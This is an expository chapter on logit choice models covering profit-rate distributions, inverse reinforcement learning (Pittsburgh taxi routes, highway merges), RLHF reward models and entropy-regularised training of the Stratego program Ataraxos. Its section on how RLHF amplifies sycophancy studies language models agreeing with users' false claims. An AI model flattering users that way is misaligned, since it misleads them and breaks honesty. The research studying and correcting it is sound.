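A stable distribution of profit rates is also consistent with very different histories of individual firms. Alfarano and colleagues describe each firm's profit rate x as a random walk with a pull towards the average m. In the Laplace case, the random part has variance D per year and the pull is D/(2s) per year, where s is the scale of the distribution. The long-run density is proportional to exp(−|x − m|/s), which does not depend on D. If s is 10 percentage points, a D of 4 gives a pull of 0.2 points a year, so a firm 10 points above average would take about 50 years to return. A D of 100 gives a pull of 5 points a year, and the same firm would return in about two years. Both economies have the same distribution of profit rates every year, but only the second has the quick competition that Smith described.

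Scharfenaker and Foley regard this as a feature of the method. They say that statistical equilibrium depends on average behaviour, and that one QRSE curve stands for a large class of dynamic models with the same averages. They warn that the equilibrium does not imply that all firms are alike, and that the method does not apply to systems out of equilibrium or to data that mix several equilibria. Scharfenaker also doubts the random-walk alternative because it assumes shocks without memory, whereas a firm's past investments affect what it can earn later.

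Their defence is reasonable for a model of the distribution, but less convincing when they present the fit as confirmation of Smith's theory, which is about capital moving between markets. Bouchaud's objection that an economy may never reach equilibrium also applies, since a curve can fit each year separately while its parameters drift. The company accounts cover the same firms year after year, so researchers could measure how quickly high profits fade and compare that with the speed competition would require.

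## Inferring a person's goals from imperfect choices

Most of the models so far start from payoffs and predict behaviour. If people choose by the logit rule, an observer can invert the formula to estimate from their choices how much they value each option. AI researchers want such estimates because goals like driving considerately or answering helpfully are hard to write down, while examples of people pursuing them are plentiful. They call the payoff a reward, and they call estimating it inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward as given and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

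As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed in 2000 to look for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. When people make mistakes, there may be no such reward. Dropping the margin doesn't help, because a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal and so fits any data. Logit choice avoids both problems because it makes mistakes unlikely instead of impossible, and because a reward of zero then predicts uniformly random choice, a prediction that data can contradict.

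### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The standard method comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described each route through a road network by its features f₁, …, fₖ, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, and took the reward of a route to be a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the observed trips. Ziebart and colleagues applied Jaynes's rule and picked the one with the most entropy, which is a Gibbs distribution:

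P(route) = exp(θ₁f₁ + … + θₖfₖ) / Z.

The weights θ that reproduce the observed averages also make the observed routes most probable. An algorithm can find them by starting with any weights and repeatedly changing each one in proportion to the observed average of its feature minus the average the formula gives with the current weights.

Suppose three routes are alike except that they have 0, 1 and 2 hard left turns, and a driver averages half a turn per trip. With a weight of zero, the formula predicts an average of one turn, so the weight must be negative. A weight of −0.83 matches the driver's average, giving the three routes probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. The driver behaves as if each hard left turn reduced the reward by 0.83 units.

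A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination. They gave each road segment a number equal to exp(its reward) times the sum of the numbers of the segments it leads to. The probability of taking a turn is the number of the segment it leads to, divided by the sum of the numbers of all the segments a driver could take from that junction. When the result of an action is partly random, their formula is only an approximation, and it requires that chance has little effect on behaviour. The formula suits road networks well because a driver who turns left ends up on the left-hand street.

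### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features. After discarding about 30% of the 13,000 or so trips as too short, circular or noisy, they fitted the feature weights to a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. Each method predicted a trip's route from its start and end points.

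| Method | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Reward with a margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Logit choice at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Logit choice among whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over choosing at each junction is statistically significant but small, about one percentage point of distance. All the drivers share one set of weights, so the test does not show whether the method can tell one person's preferences from another's.

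Because the method assigns probabilities to routes, it can also predict where a driver is going. By Bayes's rule, a destination becomes less likely when the route so far would be an inefficient way to reach it. A taxi heading west, for example, is probably not going to an eastern destination.

### Comparing two answers from a language model

Developers use the two-option version of the logit rule to train language models on human judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, gives each answer a score r, and its training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under

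P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting it is the same calculation as estimating McFadden's logit model with two alternatives.

Suppose raters prefer answer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, so r(A) − r(B) = ln 4 = 1.39 and r(B) − r(C) = ln(7/3) = 0.85. Adding these gives r(A) − r(C) = 2.23, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer A to C 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two directly.

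The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting behaviour. This is Ortega and Braun's problem with the untrained model as the default q, and its exact solution is again proportional to q·exp(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours reward. If the untrained model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, training at β = 1 changes them to 61%, 23% and 16%. At β = 3, the probability of A rises to 97%. The logit rule is thus both an assumption about the raters and the exact solution to the training problem, which real training only approximates.

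### Several people at once

Drivers merging onto a highway react to one another, so an observer who studies each driver separately may misread their choices. The natural remedy is to assume the drivers are in a quantal response equilibrium and look for the payoffs that would produce it.

Gao and Pfeffer (2012), in *Learning Game Representations from Data Using Rationality Constraints*, imagined a farmer who wants to sell fruit in a market and can watch the other sellers but sees only rough signs of what they earn. They estimated the payoffs and strategies together, penalizing combinations far from logit QRE. The penalty improved the estimates when data were scarce, and enough data can outweigh it. The method assumes that the observer already knows every player's λ, which is a strong assumption because λ varies widely between laboratory games.

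Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, extended the idea to continuous movement. In their entropic cost equilibrium, each agent at each moment picks an action with a probability density proportional to exp(−expected future cost), given how the others behave. They proved that this is the same as a Nash equilibrium in which each agent is also rewarded for the entropy of its own choices. If the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic, each agent's action follows a bell curve, which is narrower where deviations raise its cost more. They solved other games by repeatedly approximating them with games of this kind.

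The method infers each agent's costs by starting with guessed weights, simulating the equilibrium, and comparing average features, such as closeness to other cars, with the observed averages. It then adjusts one agent's weights and simulates again, because changing one agent's costs changes everyone's behaviour.

Mehr and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that cross paths while avoiding collisions. It recovered the agents' behaviour much better than an older method that treats the others as obstacles. In one two-agent task, the KL divergence for the collision-avoidance feature was 0.044, compared with 1.766 for the older method. However, the simulated agents were in an entropic cost equilibrium by construction, so the test favoured the method.

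The harder test used 87 real merges at one highway on-ramp in China. The researchers inferred nine cost weights each for the merging car and the car behind it. They then simulated each merge and compared the cars' positions with the recording over five seconds. Their method had clearly smaller errors than the obstacle method and about the same errors as the intelligent driver model, a hand-designed traffic formula whose parameters they had fitted to the same data. Here are averages from the recordings and the simulations:

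| | Recorded | Mehr and colleagues | Intelligent driver model | Obstacle method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Speed of car behind (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Distance to car ahead (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Distance to car behind (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

The method comes closest on both speeds but is furthest off on both distances, the quantities the drivers negotiate over. The researchers simulated the merges in the data set and reported no test on new ones, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence that they recovered what the drivers care about.

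### Scale, and the value of noise

The observer cannot estimate both λ and the reward, because rescaling the reward can offset a change in λ. Mehr and colleagues fixed every agent's temperature at 1, and RLHF usually does the same for raters. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wrong guess at λ only rescales the inferred reward.

A careless person's strong preference looks the same as a careful person's weak one. This ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to know which behaviour the person likes best, but it matters if the observer combines several people or uses a method that restricts the size of rewards in advance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which computes a probability distribution over possible rewards, simulated people at four levels of λ, the parameter for how consistently a person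 picks the better option, and tried each level as the observer's assumption. Slightly underestimating λ was safer than overestimating it, especially with little data. This makes sense because an observer who expects near-perfect choices will take every slip as strong evidence about the person's values.

Inferring how strongly a person prefers one option to another requires some noise in their choices. Someone who always takes the better of two options reveals only which one they prefer, whereas a logit chooser with a known λ of 1 who takes it 73% of the time reveals a utility gap of about 1. The choices must also come from settings that separate the possible goals. If quiet roads in one city are always narrow, its traffic cannot show whether drivers prefer quiet roads or narrow ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that data from several sufficiently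 different environments can yield a reward that carries over to new ones, even if the data do not determine it fully.

### Biases that look like preferences

The logit rule allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how these affect reward inference, using simulated people whose true rewards they knew. A perfect planner values each action by its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time, for example cutting the planning short to simulate a short-sighted person or inflating the probability of good outcomes to simulate an optimist. They then inferred the reward from the simulated choices, assuming either the correct bias or logit choice.

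An observer who assumes that a biased person follows logit choice could end up with less accurate beliefs about the person's goals than one who ignores the behaviour. In one grid world, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond that range. A logit chooser would do this only if the small reward were worth nearly as much as the large one, so the observer wrongly infers that it is, and more data of the same kind would strengthen that belief.

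Goals could often be inferred when the model had the right kind of bias, even if it had the wrong strength. A correctly modelled bias could even make inference easier. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so observing the driver revealed almost nothing about which reward applied. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, which revealed about half of the missing information. It is unclear whether real people's biases are regular enough to exploit this way, since Chan and colleagues tested no human subjects.

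The observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a flashy package because they couldn't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

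People who are still learning raise another difficulty. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), exact logit choice requires a person to know the value of every action perfectly and err only in choosing. A beginner's mistakes, however, come from not knowing the values.

### From raters' bias to flattery

Language models tend to agree with users who are wrong, and this often gets worse after RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the increase to the two uses of the logit rule. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction in 60% of comparisons. The reward model then scores agreement ln 1.5, or 0.41, higher than the correction. Training at β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 39%, and training at β = 5 raises it to 76%.

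The reward gap depends on the average log-odds, so the reward can favour the option that raters choose less often. For example, suppose agreement with the user wins 60% of the time against nine of ten possible corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is very clear. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correcting the user.

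Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to measure the gap in reward between answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief and answers that correct it. They added such a belief to each of a set of factual questions and generated 64 answers of each kind. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts, so optimising the reward made answers more truthful on most prompts. The researchers measured the gaps on answers they had instructed the model to slant towards agreement or correction, and these may differ from the answers it would give without that instruction.

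### Near-duplicates and divided raters

The red bus problem also affects inference. In an example from *LESS is More* (2020), a person can reach a goal by one path on the left or three nearly identical ones on the right. If the person goes left half the time, an observer using the formula will infer that the left path is worth ln 3 (about 1.10) more than each path on the right, even though the person values all four paths equally.

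When two of three equally good routes share their first stretch, logit choice at each junction gives those two 25% each and the third 50%. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a third, and they regarded equal probabilities for equal rewards as an advantage. Equal probabilities are right for routes that really differ, but if the two overlapping routes differ by a single block, the junction model is more plausible.

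In RLHF the problem arises because raters disagree and the reward model gives each answer only one score. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the best-fitting scores are equal. Now add a copy of B that raters judge exactly as they judge B, and compare every pair equally often. A gains an opponent that it usually beats, and C gains one that it usually loses to. Although the raters' preferences have not changed, the fitted scores become about 0.17 for A, 0 for both copies of B and −0.17 for C. The formula now predicts that 58% of raters prefer A to C, when only a third do.

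More pairwise comparisons would not reveal the three groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that pooling raters' choices does not recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends on which answers the developer chose to compare and on how the fitting method combines the choices.

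### How far a wrong model leads astray

No model of human choice is perfect, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that small errors in the model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward, but that under certain assumptions the reward error is at most proportional to the model error.

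One discouraging result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any recorded set of actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, measured by KL divergence, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This hypothetical person differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. Real people are unlikely to deviate in exactly those places.

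The encouraging result rules out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards as a function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between person and model.

Halving the model's error halves the bound, but the bound can still be loose. For logit choice between two options with an unknown reward gap, the curvature is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at an even split and 0.01 when the person chooses the better option 99% of the time. If choices this lopsided are possible, the bound is at least 200 times the divergence.

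Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of a model of human behavior affects the accuracy of the goals inferred with it, first with simulated short-sighted and overconfident people and then with real ones. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the researchers tried to infer the pad's horizontal position from their flying. The volunteers allowed too little for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the volunteers, then tried a series of assumed models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the human pilots, the smaller the error in the inferred position. This is encouraging for researchers who want to improve models of people, but the experiment had only one unknown number, whereas a reward model for language has to score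 almost any text.

Chan and colleagues' results are consistent with the bound, because treating a short-sighted person as a logit chooser is a large modeling error.

### Repairs

Several recent proposals keep the logit rule but correct its inputs or output. *LESS is More* makes the predicted probability of a path depend on how similar it is to the others. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, showed that the standard RLHF estimate can change considerably when someone adds near-duplicate answers. They proved that weighting each answer based on its similarity to the others prevents this.

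To reduce flattery, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would return the rate of agreement to the original 30%. They proved that the penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model, in KL divergence, that prevents an increase in agreement with false claims. They haven't tested it in training, and it needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and falsehood.

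Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own λ. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison gets

λ = 1/(1 + exp(−k(d − D))),

where d is a threshold and k sets how sharply λ falls around it. A comparison with λ near zero has almost no influence on the reward.

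One experiment used multiple-choice questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model picked the right answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after ordinary RLHF on these ratings, and 67.6% after RLHF with a separate value of the rationality parameter λ for each comparison. Setting λ to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every comparison was no better than setting it to 1, because a common λ only rescales the reward. Separate values can change which answer the reward favours. With three biased choices for every sound one, the reward favours the right answer only if the sound choices have more than three times the λ of the biased ones.

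The correction therefore depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary RLHF. For the four on which it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong, and they chose k and d on questions with known answers. Both steps need known answers, which don't exist when raters compare two poems or two pieces of personal advice.

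## Entropy in game-playing AI: the Stratego program Ataraxos

The models so far use noise to describe people and firms, but developers of game-playing programs add it on purpose. They reward a program for randomising while it trains, because without the reward it may never settle on a good strategy. They gradually withdraw the reward as the program improves. In 2025 this method produced Ataraxos, the first program to play better than the best humans at Stratego, a board game in which neither player can see what the other's pieces are.

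### Why self-play goes in circles

Chess programs improve by self-play, in which a program repeatedly plays a copy of itself and makes the moves that led to wins more likely. This works because every chess position has a best move. When players hide information from each other, the best strategy is often a mixture of moves. A poker player should bluff only some of the time, because a player who never bluffs reveals a strong hand with every bet and one who always bluffs gets called. The value of a bluff also depends on what the player would have done with other cards, since that determines what the opponent infers from the bet. As a developer of Ataraxos explains in Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026), the more often a player bluffs, the more the opponent expects it and the less each bluff is worth.

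Plain self-play tends to cycle in such games. If a program bluffs too much, its copy learns to call, so bluffing starts to lose and the program stops. Calling then wastes money, so the copy stops calling, and bluffing pays again. Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that the learning rules behind self-play can cycle instead of reaching a Nash equilibrium, in both one-move and many-move games.

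Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of this. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Let π be the program's current policy, the usual AI term for a mixed strategy, and let q be a move's expected payoff against the copy, which also plays π. A standard update multiplies each move's probability by exp(ηq), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose π is 0.5 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. Rock's expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper's is 0.3 and scissors' is −0.2. With η = 0.2 the new policy is (0.490, 0.318, 0.192). The KL divergence between the equilibrium, one third each, and the policy has risen from 0.0702 to 0.0710, even though rock was too common and has become rarer.

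The divergence rises at every step. Because the three payoffs q always add up to zero, it grows by ln Σ π exp(ηq). Since exp(x) is at least 1 + x, and a program's average payoff against its own copy is zero, the sum is at least 1 and its logarithm cannot be negative. The policy moves from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors and back, in ever wider cycles. A smaller η slows the drift but does not stop it.

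### Adding a magnet

The remedy is to add a bonus of α times the entropy of each player's policy to that player's reward. The best reply to any opponent is then logit choice with λ = 1/α, so two players who both reply this way are in a quantal response equilibrium. A zero-sum game has exactly one such equilibrium, and the bonus damps the cycles so that the policy can settle into it.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…*, turned this idea into an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. At each step it replaces the policy π with the policy π′ that maximises

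Σ π′ᵢqᵢ − α Σ π′ᵢ ln(π′ᵢ/ρᵢ) − (1/η) Σ π′ᵢ ln(π′ᵢ/πᵢ).

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second is a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet, and has the same form as Ortega and Braun's penalty for leaving a default. If ρ is uniform, this penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus up to a constant. The last sum is a KL penalty for changing the policy too much at once. This matters because the payoffs q were correct only against the old policy, and the opponent is changing too.

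Setting the derivative with respect to π′ᵢ to zero and multiplying by η gives

(1 + αη) ln π′ᵢ = ln πᵢ + αη ln ρᵢ + ηqᵢ + constant,

and so

π_new ∝ [π ρ^(αη) exp(ηq)]^(1/(1+αη)).

At α = 0 this is the plain update. For positive α, the policy stops changing only when π ∝ ρ exp(q/α). If ρ is uniform, this condition gives the logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

Here is one step for the same rock-paper-scissors policy, with α = η = 0.2. The magnet is uniform, so it multiplies all three weights by the same number, which cancels when the weights are rescaled.

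| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy π | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Expected payoff q | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| π exp(0.2q) | 0.490 | 0.319 | 0.192 |
| The same to the power 1/1.04 | 0.504 | 0.333 | 0.205 |
| New policy | 0.484 | 0.320 | 0.197 |

The power of 1/1.04 flattens the distribution slightly, which is enough to make the divergence from the equilibrium fall from 0.0702 to 0.0658 instead of rising.

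### What the theorem covers

Sokota and D'Orazio's group proved that this works in every two-player zero-sum game with a payoff table. If both players update at the same time, the KL divergence between the QRE and their policies shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per step, provided that

η ≤ α/L²,

where L is the largest payoff in the table, ignoring its sign. In rock-paper-scissors L is 1, so 0.2 is the largest step that the theorem allows at α = 0.2. The divergence then halves at least every 18 steps. At α = 0.02 the step size can be at most 0.02 as well, and the guaranteed halving time rises to about 1,700 steps. Low temperatures bring the equilibrium closer to Nash but make it slower to reach, which is a good reason to start warm and cool down.

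The theorem assumes that players know the exact expected payoffs. For games with several moves, it also requires updating the probabilities of whole sequences of moves. Updating each decision separately is far easier to combine with a neural network. The researchers had no proof that this version converges, but it did in all four games they tried: two simplified forms of poker, liar's dice and a hidden-information version of the board game Hex.

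They then lowered α and η over time, hoping to reach the Nash equilibrium itself, and measured exploitability, which is how much an opponent who knows the policy can gain by playing the best reply to it. On the same four games, the method did as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard algorithm for solving poker-like games, though an improved version of that algorithm did best. In Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, magnetic mirror descent needed fewer than 1,000 iterations to reach an exploitability that had taken an earlier regularised method 200,000.

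These games are tiny, and the algorithm's simplicity turned out to matter more than its performance on them. According to MIT News, researchers had long assumed that algorithms grounded in game theory would clearly beat general-purpose learning methods when information is hidden. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) describes a later comparison in which PPO, a widely used general-purpose method, did better than several specialised methods once it had a suitable entropy bonus.

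### Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and wins by capturing the other's Flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. Strong poker programs keep track of every hand an opponent might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 such hands, while Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces.

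In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained two neural networks together, one to arrange the pieces and one to move them. The arranging network gets an entropy bonus. The magnet for the moving network picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. If the magnet were uniform over moves, it would pick a Scout, which can travel any distance in a straight line, more often than a piece that can move only one square.

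Ataraxos's developers consider the coordination of regularisation and step size their main innovation. In training round t, the strength of the moving network's magnet is 0.05/t^0.3, so it falls from 0.05 to 0.002 over about 42,000 rounds. The learning rate, which controls how much each round changes the network, stays at its maximum for roughly the first 2,300 rounds and then falls to a twentieth of its maximum. If play were in equilibrium at each temperature, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the best move would be about 1.2 times as likely as a move that lowered the expected result by 0.01 at the start of training, and over a hundred times as likely at the end.

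Lowering the temperature gradually is called annealing, after the slow cooling that makes metal less brittle. The program stayed weak when the researchers annealed too cautiously. When they annealed too aggressively, it improved quickly at first, but then its entropy collapsed, and it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit. The researchers compare the remaining entropy to a reserve of energy that training uses up.

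During a game, Ataraxos also searches ahead. Before each move, a third network, the belief network, samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces based on what has happened so far, which it was trained to do on self-play games. The program tries every legal move against these arrangements, has the moving network play both sides for the rest of a 40-move continuation, and averages that network's estimates of who is winning. Each turn uses 1,000 such continuations and takes a little over a second.

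The averages serve as q in one more step of magnetic mirror descent, with α = 0.002 and 1/η = 0.02, and the program draws its move at random from the resulting policy. If one move scores 0.05 better than another, this step multiplies its odds relative to the other by almost ten. The researchers could allow much larger changes here than in training because the step affects only the current position and uses better estimates.

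They measured what each part of the search adds, using Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use:

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Moving network alone | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the magnet | 2174 |
| Search with beliefs that assume random opponents | 2148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the moving network's policy | 1733 |

A gap of 123 Elo points means the full search should score about 67% against the network alone. Without the penalty for leaving the network's policy, search plays much worse than the network alone, because it uses the same network to simulate the opponent and exploits quirks that other opponents don't share. The effects of the magnet and the learned beliefs are less certain, since the margins of error overlap with those of the full search. The researchers also warn that Elo describes skill in Stratego imperfectly.

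### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four world and 15 Dutch championships and has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He earned $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

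If the players had been equally good and the games independent, the chance of such a lopsided result would have been about 1 in 4,000. The games were not really independent, since Niemeijer changed his play as he went along, but that should have helped him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

The program's style reflects its training for unpredictability. Players found it hard to identify its pieces from their movements and thought some of its bluffs were too risky for a human to try. It used some other popular bluffs less than people do. Niemeijer's results also suggest that it is hard to exploit, but this evidence is limited because one person can test only a few ideas in 20 games.

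Training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. The two playing networks trained for a week on 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, and the belief network trained for four days on four of them. Much of the saving comes from engineering, including a fast simulator that runs on the same chips. The researchers also trained the moving network on at most a quarter of the moves in each batch, those that seemed to change the outcome most, which made each round about 2.5 times faster and improved play. In tests with three training runs each, removing this filter, the magnet's annealing or the learning rate's annealing made a substantial difference. The researchers did not readjust the other settings after removing a part, so these tests may overstate how necessary each part is.

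### DeepNash

The main earlier attempt was DeepNash, which DeepMind (2022) said had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, a website for online Stratego. DeepNash also used regularisation. According to Physics Today, each training cycle starts with a reference policy that the program must stay close to. The program learns to play the game under this constraint, and the solution becomes the reference policy for the next cycle. Holeček and Lisý note that the underlying method provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, whereas magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet does not.

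DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that its developers counted on Gravon in April 2022. The Ataraxos researchers argue that this is weak evidence of how it would do against top human players, since most strong players had left the site and the opponents did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, with losses to Niemeijer and most of the other highly ranked players it met. DeepNash and Ataraxos have never played each other. When the Ataraxos researchers proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

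DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, more than 30 times as many as Ataraxos. Its training would have cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based on one developer's recollection that it took two to three months. Errors in that recollection can't explain the gap in cost between the two programs. But DeepNash also used older hardware and chose its moves without searching ahead, so the gap doesn't show how much better one form of regularisation is than another.

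### Other games

The same team built programs for three more games. Barrage is a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. In four series of 50 games against players ranked among the world's top four, the program won every time:

| Opponent (world rank) | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | no | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | no | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | no | 26 | 21 | 3 |
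| Pim Niemeijer (1) | yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Niemeijer did worse in his second series, even though he had already had 50 games to learn how the program arranges its pieces. His decline is evidence that the search is useful.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The highest score is 25. When all players used search, the program averaged 24.65 and scored perfectly in 78% of games with two players, and 24.86 and 90% with three. These were new records, as were its results with four and five players. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game where one player plays against a team of two, it beat the best earlier program by 0.20 points a deal, with a standard error of 0.015.

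The convergence theorem covers neither Hanabi, which has no opponent, nor *dou dizhu*, which has three players. In Hanabi, the researchers annealed the entropy bonus only to about 80% of its initial strength by the end of training. The bonus probably helps there by making the program try more moves, since teammates with a common score have no reason to keep countering each other's strategies.

### A fixed magnet leaves a gap

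Holeček and Lisý object that magnetic mirror descent targets a QRE rather than a Nash equilibrium, so the resulting policy stays exploitable however long it trains. In one version of matching pennies, for example, Row wins 2 from Column if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 otherwise. In Nash equilibrium, Row shows heads 40% of the time and wins 0.2 a round on average, whatever Column does. In the QRE at α = 1, Row shows heads 49% of the time, and if Column notices and always shows tails, Row's average winnings fall to 0.02. At α = 0.1, Row shows heads 41% of the time and wins at least 0.18 on average.

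Annealing narrows the gap, as in this example, but the theorem assumes a constant α. The 2022 paper tested annealing without proving that it converges. As the halving times above show, convergence is harder to guarantee as α falls, because the guaranteed speed falls with α². If α falls too quickly, the policy can lag behind the equilibrium it is following. Ataraxos anneals α, approximates its policy with a neural network, and estimates payoffs from samples, none of which the theorem covers. The support for its training method is therefore empirical. Nobody can compute the best reply to a policy in a game as large as Stratego, so the exploitability of Ataraxos is unknown.

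### Magnets that follow the player

A uniform magnet pulls towards every move, including moves that no sensible player would make. Suppose one move is good and every other move is worse by 3α. In the QRE, the player chooses a bad move 5% of the time if there is only one, and 83% of the time if there are 99. This is the red bus problem again, because the number of options affects the result even when the extra ones add nothing.

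Maidment and colleagues studied this with modified versions of rock-paper-scissors and two small card games. In one set, they added a forfeit move that is worse than losing. In another, to make a move, the player had to walk across a grid to the right square before time ran out, or else forfeit. Most sequences of steps on the grid end in a forfeit.

Their remedy, EMAgnet, is a magnet that trails behind the program. It is a second copy of the network, and after each update its weights θ_mag move a small fraction τ of the way towards the current weights θ:

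new θ_mag = (1 − τ) × old θ_mag + τθ.

Once the program stops forfeiting, the magnet soon stops pulling it towards forfeits. The magnet is also a blend of the program's recent strategies, so it keeps pulling towards a mixture. The penalty can therefore stay at a constant strength. If the magnet comes to equal the policy (ρ = π), the condition π ∝ ρ exp(q/α) requires every move that the policy uses to have the same payoff. The moves that a player mixes in a Nash equilibrium meet the same condition. DeepNash's changing reference policies work on a similar principle, and a moving magnet had already been tested on small games in the 2022 paper.

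EMAgnet had the lowest exploitability in all six modified games. In rock-paper-scissors on a grid, it converged within 2 million steps of play, while PPO with a uniform magnet and steady annealing learned almost nothing for the first 7 million. Its advantage was smaller in the unmodified games, and it had none in rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. All nine games are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, and the benefit in a game as large as Stratego is untested.

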